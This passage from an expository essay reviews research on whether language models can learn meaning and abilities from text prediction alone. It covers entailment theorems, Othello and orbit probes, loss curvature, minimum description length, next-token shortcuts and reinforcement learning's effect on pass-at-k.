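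A colour wheel shows why a few examples can be enough to link words to colours. Eight words can be matched to eight evenly spaced colours in 40,320 ways, so specifying the right match takes 15.3 bits. Someone who has learned from text which colours are neighbours has only 16 possibilities left (eight rotations, each with a mirror image), or 4 bits. Seeing one named colour leaves two possibilities, and seeing a second leaves one, unless it is directly opposite the first. Text therefore supplies about 11 of the 15.3 bits, though Bender and Koller are right that no amount of text could supply the last 4 in this example.

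Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that a speaker needs even those last bits to refer. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), they draw on a philosophical tradition that explains reference by a word's history. We can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, because our use of the name descends from people who had. A language model's words may refer in the same way. This account of reference is plausible, but being able to refer to a coconut in this way isn't enough to help someone find one.

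According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The review also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' representations, not by thought experiment alone. Piantadosi and Hill agree, because in their view neither a network's training data nor its design determines how its internal states relate to each other.

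### A limit on learning from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They conceded that such code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should produce. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) investigated how much a learner could get from such statements. Their learner has an advantage over any real one because it is told, on request, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. To succeed, it must represent each expression in a way that determines, for every context, which other expressions have the same value.

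A learner can give expressions with equal values the same representation if each expression's value never changes. For each expression, it goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value. "2+2" and "1+3" both lead to "4", so they get the same representation.

Learning what expressions mean from text alone can be impossible if their values depend on context. For example, suppose programs print whether a number n is less than M, where M is a hidden whole number or infinity. If a learner asks about values of n up to 500 and n is less than M every time, M could be infinite or 501. The learner ends up with the same representation in both cases, although the correct outputs differ once n reaches 501. Asking about more values of n doesn't solve this, because a larger finite M would still fit all the answers.

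The theorem is weaker evidence against the compression thesis than it sounds, because it requires perfect answers for infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of a million. A learner that could run the programs but not see M would face the same difficulty, so the hidden value seems to be more of an obstacle than the restriction to text. A Solomonoff mixture given the outputs in order would need only about as many extra bits as it takes to describe M. The researchers make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

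### Entailment from an ideal predictor

A year later, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) presented a result that favours learning from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. The paper proved that, given some assumptions about the people who wrote the text, a perfect predictor's probabilities are enough to determine which sentences entail which.

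In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to have no cats, one or two, and the only available sentences are "I have no cats", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". A speaker with two cats has two true sentences and picks each half the time. The probability of "I have two cats" followed by "I have a cat" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. Saying "I have two cats" twice also has a probability of 1/12. These probabilities are equal because "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats", and the probabilities differ. "I have a cat" followed by "I have two cats" has a probability of 1/12, but "I have a cat" twice has 5/12, because it is the only true sentence available to a speaker with one cat. In general, x entails y exactly when y is as likely to follow x as x is to follow itself.

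Real speakers are more selective. The main theorem is about speakers who follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice, which are roughly to be informative and brief. The more bits a sentence saves in describing the world to the listener, the more probable it is, and the longer or more complex it is, the less probable. The proof assumes that listeners absorb everything at once, so a sentence that follows from what they have already heard saves no bits. Repeating y is pure effort, and comparing how often speakers repeat y with how often they stop after it measures that effort. If x entails y, saying y after x is equally pointless, which gives

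p(x, then y) ÷ p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) ÷ p(y, then stop).

By the theorem, this holds if and only if x entails y. Every term is the probability of a piece of text, so in this idealised setting text probabilities are enough to determine entailment, which is a relation between meanings.

The theorem requires a perfect predictor, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that a real model is close enough. The formula depends on the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, which rarely happens. Suppose it happens once in 100,000 sentences and a model's estimate is too low by a factor of eight. The error adds 3 bits each time but only 0.00003 bits per sentence on average, so training does little to correct it. Counting sentences in a large collection isn't a better way to estimate this probability. Merrill and colleagues estimate that four-word sentences would require a collection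 of about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten-word sentences would require 10^17.

### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They scored each pair of sentences by subtracting the logarithm of the right side from the logarithm of the left. By the theorem, the score should be near zero for entailed pairs and higher for the rest. The scores separated the two groups better than chance on several standard collections, but entailed pairs scored higher, contrary to the theorem.

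This is probably because people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles allow. The researchers found that 0.24 per cent of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles followed from the five sentences before them. Speakers who avoided all redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. People restate things to explain or summarise, so it is often natural to add a sentence that follows from earlier ones.

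The result is good evidence that the models' probabilities reflect relations between the meanings of sentences. On the broad collections, models with fewer bits per byte also did better at the reversed test, as the compression thesis would predict. The result is weaker evidence that anyone could read meanings off the probabilities, because the researchers needed labelled examples to learn which way the test worked. Shared vocabulary may also explain part of the result, since an entailed sentence tends to repeat words from the first sentence, and the researchers' comparison with sentence length doesn't rule this out.

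### Decoding a state and changing it

Researchers can also look for a model of the world inside the network itself. The classic example comes from Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal. They then examined it in three steps:

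1. Decode a state. They recorded the network's internal numbers during many games and trained a small separate program, called a probe, to work out from them whether each square was empty, black or white.
2. Intervene. They changed the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on some square, while the list of moves stayed the same.
3. Compare behaviour. They checked whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

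The probe recovered the board, and the network's predictions changed to match the alterations. Altering the decoded board and checking the predictions matters because the probe may have calculated the board from the network's record of the moves. If changing the decoded board changes the predicted moves in the right way, the network must be using something that works like a board.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, because a probe can miss a state that is there if the tester describes it in the wrong terms. Li's team used a fairly complicated probe, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a simple one was enough if it looked for "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white. However, a successful intervention does not show that the network computes the board with a single tidy procedure. A later analysis found that its calculations looked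 more like a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

### Orbits without gravity

A network may use its model of a board only to predict the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good predictor applies what it has learned to a new task. Their main example was gravity, which Piantadosi and Hill had used as an analogy.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were very accurate, even for systems it had not seen. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

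Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, or fine-tuned it, to output the force between each planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples gave five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so distance played no part. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

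### The inductive-bias probe

The force test examines a single quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. How a learner generalizes from a few examples reveals its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it tends to assume. If a network has learned to represent Othello games in terms of boards, it should treat two lists of moves that lead to the same board alike, even in a new task.

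To test this, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled lists of moves. They repeated this 100 times with new labels and checked the network's answers on other lists. One score measures how consistently it gives the same answer for lists that lead to the same board, and another measures how well it distinguishes different boards. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves with an untrained one. The last three columns show how accurately each learned ordinary facts about the board.

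| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards kept apart | Who has more discs | Where black has more discs, top or bottom | Who has more discs on the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

The first two scores indicated that learning to predict moves gave the network no bias towards boards, although more than 99 per cent of its top predictions were legal. The network tended to treat boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense because it was trained to predict those moves. A transformer receives the whole list of moves at every step, so it can compute the parts of the board it needs each time without ever assembling the rest.

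But the last three columns support the opposite conclusion. Learning to predict moves cut errors in judging who has more discs by about four-fifths, so the network must have learned a good deal about the board that it could use elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues stress that networks with better probe scores also did better on these tasks. That pattern was strong for the edge question, but the correlations for who has more discs were about 0.5, which is weak evidence with only five network designs. The random labels may be a harsh test, because nobody needs to learn an arbitrary fact about every board.

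### What the orbit experiment shows about compression

A supporter of the compression thesis can object that the network didn't need to learn about forces to predict the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse that Kepler's laws were enough to predict. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so even a perfect compressor of these orbits could ignore it, although the force in Newton's law is proportional to that mass.

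Vafa and colleagues addressed part of this objection. They repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies whose masses were closer to equal, so that both bodies moved noticeably. In the tests of the force law, they also gave the network two known forces from each system, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. The resulting law was still wrong, with force proportional to m₁ ÷ e^r.

The formulas may understate what the network had learned, because of how the researchers trained it to predict forces. In the simulated systems, planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000, suns' masses by a factor of 10 and typical distances by a factor of 140, so the forces varied by a factor of about two billion. Training minimised the squared error, which depends almost entirely on the largest forces. The method that recovered Newton's law avoided this problem by copying the forces of the most similar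 known cases. But scale can't explain the poor force predictions in our own solar system, because there the researchers had rescaled the forces for each planet.

The same paper includes a small test of three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force filled in for 10 of them, and had to supply the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Newton's law gives a short rule that fits the data. In the paper's example, multiplying a known force by the squared distance gives about 0.0212, and dividing that by the squared distance at the last position gives the force there, about 0.0000323. The law must have appeared many times in the models' training data, but they mostly did badly at applying it to unlabelled numbers. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this is weak evidence about current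 ones.

The orbit experiment doesn't refute ideal sufficiency, because Newton's law saves almost no bits over Kepler's laws when the data include only orbits. It begins to save bits when the data also include falling stones and tides, which Kepler's laws don't cover. Queloz and Beckmann likewise say Newton's advance was to unify mechanics on Earth and in the heavens. But the experiment is good evidence that a network can predict one kind of data very well without finding the deepest law behind it. The network's design also matters. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but they had built his laws of motion into it.

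### Separating memory from skill in the weights

A language model contains both memorised passages and general skills, and researchers have begun to separate the two in the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a particular direction.

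Suppose a small change to the weights in one direction ruins the recitation of one passage and affects nothing else. The curvature might be 100 for that passage and zero for 999 others, which averages 0.1. A direction that contributes a little to every text might have a curvature of 2 for each, so its average is 2. Directions used for general skills therefore have high curvature when averaged over a large body of text, while those used only to recite a memorised passage are nearly flat.

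Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, from about 20 million tokens of text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly. In one layer, memorised text activated the flatter half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26 per cent more strongly. The two kinds of text still overlapped heavily in the directions they activated.

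They then removed the flattest directions. The model recited much less memorised text, including passages they hadn't targeted. It also got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. But it could still answer questions when given the facts, and its logical reasoning held up and sometimes improved.

This experiment connects with description length because the more sharply curved a direction is, the more precisely we have to specify its value. Each fourfold increase in curvature takes one more bit. To shorten the description of the weights, we would therefore drop the flattest directions first, which is nearly what the researchers did. In this model, lossy compression of the weights removed memorised text and left reasoning largely intact. That supports the idea that general skills are the more compressible part of what a model learns.

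Arithmetic is hard to interpret because it has short general rules but behaved like memorised material. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it relies on narrow, specialised directions, which would fit GPT-4's trouble with unfamiliar number bases. But arithmetic also needs exact results, so almost any damage might harm it before harming reasoning that tolerates small errors. The researchers' better evidence is that removing the flat directions did the most harm to the tasks that used them most.

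Curvature is also more informative about groups of examples than about single ones. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature in image generators with respect to the image instead of the weights. The model shifted to memorising at the point in training when curvature on training images diverged from curvature on new images. But curvature couldn't show how many copies of a particular image the training data contained, and it peaked when memorisation was already high.

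### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can have identical outputs, and so identical losses, even if only one is orderly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared small networks that draw a picture by calculating the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used ordinary training to make others draw the same pictures.

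The bred and trained networks produced nearly identical outputs but represented them differently. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest intact. In the trained network, information about a single feature was scattered over many parts, and changing one weight distorted several features at once. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation and suspect that large networks have the same problem.

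Their suspicion needs more evidence than these pictures provide. A network trained on a single image gains nothing from being easy to modify, whereas a language model has to predict many variations on the same theme. If opening the mouth means changing one 16-bit weight in the orderly network and 100 in the disorderly one, the next picture in a series takes 16 bits with the first and 1,600 with the second. A prequential code for the whole series would favour the orderly network, although the code for the first picture doesn't. The pictures don't show whether ordinary training finds the orderly solution, even when it would save bits.

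*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a more general form of the problem, in which two representations match on everything observed but differ on what would happen if someone intervened. The trained and bred skulls are an example, and so are two theories of the planets that predict the same ellipses but different forces.

### What a low loss guarantees

A model that predicts text well must distinguish between situations that call for different predictions, if those situations are common enough. Suppose two equally common situations look alike on the surface, but a certain word comes next with a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A model that can tell them apart needs 0.47 bits on average to encode whether the word appears, and one that can't needs 1 bit. If the model's average loss is within 0.01 bits per word of the best possible, it can miss this distinction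 on at most about one word in 50. If the situations come up less often than that, the model could miss the distinction every time.

The guarantee covers only the model's behavior on text like that used to measure its loss. It does not establish whether the model stores a board or works out a few squares at a time, or whether it will use the board for a new task. It also does not cover distinctions that never affect the text, such as the force on a planet whose orbit is already known.

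Testers can make the guarantee much more informative by measuring surprisal only where a distinction matters. In Sutskever's detective novel, they would measure it at the murderer's name instead of averaging over the whole book. They could then change one clue so that it points to another suspect and check whether the probability shifts to that suspect's name. This applies the Othello intervention to the text, so it needs no access to the weights.

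## Separating the effect of predictive loss from everything else in training

A language model's ability may come from its network design, its training text or reinforcement learning as well as from a low predictive loss. During a test, running code or searching through many candidate answers can also help.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of predictive loss in two ways. The first is to compare models that have the same loss on the same text but differ in something else, such as size or training method. If loss is all that matters, the models should be equally capable. The second is to keep the network and the data the same and change what training minimises. If minimising some other quantity gives better results, predictive loss was not the best quantity to minimise.

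### Equal loss, unequal ability

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in missing words in artificial text and compared those with almost equal losses. They generated the text with a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal numbers, a hidden grammatical symbol used to build the sentence.

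| Network | Loss | Symbol A identified | Symbol B identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The researchers sabotaged a network for the second row, which no developer would do, but more realistic differences also affected performance on the later tasks. Networks kept improving at these tasks after their loss had levelled off, and larger networks beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 points.

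The lookup table is an imaginary network that represents a sentence only as the list of correct probabilities for each missing word. It comes close to the test needed for ideal sufficiency, a perfect predictor in a world with known probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst scores of the three. The classifier could only take weighted sums of the probabilities, though, so a more complex one might have extracted more from them. A compressionist can also object that the table minimises only L(D|M), while L(M) would be enormous.

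Liu and colleagues found that the loss had less curvature around the more able networks. The sabotaged network had 2.4 times the total curvature of the ordinary one. Lower curvature means the weights need less precision, as in OLMo 2. If the curvature differed by that factor in every direction, the ordinary network would need about 0.6 fewer bits per weight, or 150 million fewer bits for its 235 million weights. A supporter of the compression thesis can therefore say that the two networks compressed the text equally well, but the ordinary one was itself more compressible. This explanation works less well for the larger networks, which have more weights to describe.

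Newer experiments on more realistic models had similar results. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. In three of the five groups tested, some models with a lower loss did worse on later tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained two models on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 layers and the other with 256 layers half as wide. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the two models were about the same size. The wider model had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tasks.

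A slight difference between two models could be due to chance, and none of these cases involves a large gap in loss. They fit the pattern Huang and colleagues found, in which scores were typically about three points above or below the line. Loss doesn't fully determine ability, but these results don't show whether a large drop in loss reliably improves it.

### Counting equal runs of a and b

The effect of changing what training minimises is easiest to study in a language with one known rule. Every string in the language aⁿbⁿ is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. To predict these strings perfectly, a network has to count.

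Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, generated strings by adding another a with probability 0.7 and switching to b's with probability 0.3. A perfect predictor needs 0.51 bits for each a and 1.74 bits for the first b. The rest takes no bits, because the number of a's determines the remaining b's and where the string ends. The string aaabbb therefore takes 3.28 bits.

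Lan and colleagues built a small network by hand that adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b. They trained networks of the same design in 3,360 ways, varying the amount of data, the penalties on the weights and other settings. The best trained network had the same loss as the handmade one to three figures (0.358), but from n = 73 onwards it wrongly accepted strings with one b too few. On the predictable parts of strings up to n = 1,500, it was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the handmade network.

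The difference in loss between the two is too small to detect because long strings are so rare. A run of 73 or more a's occurs about once in 200 billion strings. Even if the trained network used 100 extra bits on each of them, its average loss would rise by less than a billionth of a bit per string, and more training data would hardly help.

The usual remedy for overfitting is to penalise large weights. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Both favour the wrong network here, because reliable counting in this design needs some large weights, such as 127. Minimum description length instead penalises the number of bits needed to encode each weight. In Lan and colleagues' code, each weight is a fraction, and a fraction with longer numbers takes more bits. The weight 127 takes 19 bits, whereas 0.357, or 357/1000, takes 41. The correct, handmade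 network therefore gets a better (lower) score than the trained one, about 3,920 compared with 5,880.

The researchers also made small random changes to the handmade network's weights, and none improved its score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random change turns whole numbers into long fractions. Almost any network with simple weights would therefore pass the test, including one that had learned the wrong rule.

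### What minimum description length keeps

A fairer test lets a search move between simple networks. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) did this for six small languages with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. The starting population included a perfect network, so the experiment tests whether each objective keeps a correct solution, not whether it can find one. The table shows how much each winning network's codelength on test strings exceeded the best possible.

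| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

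On the language of equal runs of a and b, the network chosen with the L1 penalty encoded the training strings in 31 fewer bits than the one chosen by MDL, but its own description was 321 bits longer, so it had fitted chance patterns in the sample. When the search could change only the weights and not the structure, the ordinary penalties did about as well as MDL on the two simplest languages and worse on the rest.

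MDL did not always select the perfect network. For brackets of two kinds, it selected a slightly wrong network of 327 bits, although another search found a perfect one of 490 bits. The perfect network saves only about 9 bits on the 500 training strings, so offsetting its extra 163 bits would take more than 9,000 strings. The choice was correct by MDL's own standard, which guarantees the true rule only when the savings on the data justify the extra bits needed to state it. For the fragment of English, the selected network gave zero probability to something that occurred in the test, and the researchers had to adjust the score to keep it finite.

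MDL can also find correct solutions. In earlier work that Lan and colleagues describe, from 2022, networks evolved to minimise description length learned several such languages, including aⁿbⁿ, correctly for strings of any length. Together these results favour the two-part sum L(M) + L(D|M) over loss alone, so they support the compression thesis but count against the idea that lowering the loss is enough. How far this extends to language models is unknown. Abudy and colleagues had not tried MDL on transformers, and gradient descent, the method that trains large networks, can't minimise a count of bits because the count jumps whenever a weight changes.

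### A shortcut in next-token training

Training may not reach the right solution even when that solution has the lowest loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) with a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node. The network receives a shuffled list of the links, along with the names of the central node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The easy method is to start at the goal, follow the links back to the centre, and reverse the path.

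In ordinary training, the network is given the correct path so far and predicts the next node. After the first step, it can look up which link leaves the current node, without knowing where the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later nodes. Only predicting the first node requires looking ahead, and that one prediction provides too little guidance for the network to discover the whole method.

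Suppose there are five arms of four nodes each, with labels drawn from 100 numbers. Guessing the labels at random gives a loss of 26.6 bits per path. The shortcut reduces this to 2.3 bits, which is the uncertainty about which of the five arms to take. The loss has then fallen by more than 90 per cent, but the network still picks the wrong arm four times out of five. In the experiments, transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, both did about as badly on new graphs as choosing an arm at random, even after 200,000 training examples. When the researchers started a network down the wrong arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end.

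Writing the path backwards solved the problem, even for networks trained from scratch. Codelength alone does not easily explain this, because the graph determines the path completely and an ideal compressor needs no extra bits in either direction. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective. The failure therefore counts against practical sufficiency but not against ideal sufficiency.

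Other remedies make the network predict further ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the path so far from the network and had it predict the whole path at once, which worked on some of the easier graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained a network to predict the next token and the order in which later tokens would appear. This was the only method with perfect accuracy on the hardest of the paper's four graphs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a network that also predicts its own next internal state, and reports success rates close to 100 per cent on every graph tested.

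A supporter can fairly defend prediction in general by pointing out that all these remedies are still forms of prediction. But developers usually measure next-token loss, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that three other ways of adding longer-range predictions made next-token prediction worse.

### Planning ahead in creative tasks

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to tasks with many right answers. Its example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever writes the joke has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

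In a simplified version, the network learns from triplets that contain two siblings followed by their parent, then has to produce new triplets. The sensible method is to choose a parent and then two of its children. With 10 parents of 50 children each, this requires learning 500 parent-child links. But a network that predicts from left to right can work out the parent from the siblings already given, so training does little to make it choose the parent first. Without that step, it has to learn which siblings go together, and there are about 25,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

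The researchers scored networks by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Training a language model with 2 billion weights to predict several tokens at once raised this score nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks, mainly because the model repeated less of its training data. Among smaller networks, diffusion models, which fill in a whole sequence gradually instead of from left to right, scored up to five times higher than models trained to predict the next token. Putting a string of random characters before each training example also helped, though the researchers say they don't know why. It allowed a network to produce varied answers even when it always chose the most probable next token.

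This failure is less severe than the one with the star graph. Nagarajan and colleagues describe it as inefficient use of data and expect the gap to shrink as training sets grow. On a more realistic task, summarising news articles, the gain in variety was small and did not appear in every test.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning is the hardest influence to separate from pretraining, because the strongest models have had both. In the usual method for mathematics and programming, the model attempts a problem, a computer checks the answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This could teach the model something new or make it more reliable at what pretraining had already taught it.

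Researchers try to distinguish these with pass-at-k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained (base) model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 5.5 to 30 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96 per cent for the base model and 50 per cent for the trained model.

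Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on answers written by a stronger one, did increase the range of problems the smaller model could solve.

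Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. They checked 25 very hard problems that the base model had solved from a school arithmetic benchmark, and it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The programming results are even stronger evidence, because a program can almost never pass a full set of software tests by luck.

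Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained models' answers were already probable under the base model, since it needed few bits per token to encode them. This argument is weaker because an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few decisive ones. If 260 tokens in a 6,500-token answer each took 3 extra bits, the average would rise by only 0.12 bits per token, but the base model would be 2^780 times less likely to write that answer.

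Other researchers think reinforcement learning does more than make existing solutions more likely. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that models learn new skills by combining old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at both 1 and 256 attempts for models from three families. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability and gives guidance from a teacher before applying reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from the teacher, as in distillation.

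*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterward. The base model could also solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from better answer formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

### Borrowing a few decisions

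Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the decisions that reinforcement learning changes. They ran a base model with 4 billion weights alongside a version trained with reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models ranked different next tokens highest, the researchers used the token from the reinforcement-learning version. The base model generated the rest, about 96 per cent of the text.

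| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The borrowed tokens produced most of the improvement on a single attempt. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to produce about a third of that improvement. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the trained model when to check its work, which is more useful than checking out of habit.

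With 256 attempts, the combination beat the trained model by 6 points, a statistically significant difference. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, because the confidence interval just includes zero. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own score at 256 attempts suggests. Zhang and colleagues say this does not prove that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have found, and they call the debate unresolved.

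Current evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning runs on small models mostly make them more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, while longer or guided training can probably add new ones. Extending either conclusion to the leading systems is risky because they are much larger and have probably had far more reinforcement learning.

If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining had already produced the abilities, which supports the compression thesis's claim that a low loss is enough, whereas evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities would count against it. But even if they are right, the support is limited, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if something else can recognise the right answer.

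### Are reward and search compression too?

A compressionist can reply that reward, search and tools are also kinds of compression. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, make this claim measurable. A sender and a receiver share a model and its tools, and the sender transmits what the receiver still needs to reconstruct a target, such as the answer to a question. A better system should need a shorter message.

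A language model needed 9.8 bits per move to encode chess games as ordinary text. When a program listed the legal moves and the model divided its probability among those alone, it needed 6.5, so the program saved 3.3 bits per move. Documents relevant to a question reduced the length of the encoded answer from 24.5 bits to 6.2, while irrelevant ones reduced it only to 21.5. Searching through 64 summaries of a short story instead of trying only one shortened the message needed to regenerate an equivalent story from 292 bits to 128.

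Measuring in bits is useful when success is rare. A tool that raises the chance of a correct answer from 2^−100 to 2^−10 saves 90 bits, although an ordinary test would show almost constant failure with or without the tool. In other cases, bits add little information beyond the success rate. In one experiment on proteins, feedback from a checking program reduced the average message from 403 bits to 28. Under the paper's coding rules, a success takes about 6 bits, and the averages imply that a failure takes more than 1,000. The saving therefore mostly reflects a rise in the success rate from 68 to 98 per cent.

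The measure also doesn't count any information the sender and receiver already share. Qin and Zhang acknowledge that tools move information out of the message and into what the two sides share, and they consider it a strength that the result depends on what is shared. But if both sides had an answer key, every answer would take 0 bits to send, and Block's table of conversations would be a perfect compressor. The 18 bits that relevant documents saved partly measure what was in the documents.

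A more basic problem is that any rise in success can be restated as a saving in bits. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of a right answer from 1 to 60 per cent, the answer takes 5.9 fewer bits by definition. The claim that more successful systems compress better is then circular, as it was with the KoLMogorov Test. The reply also changes what the system is supposed to compress, from what people write, as in pretraining, to what somebody has decided to reward. These two goals can conflict, since training a model for conversation makes it worse at compressing ordinary text.

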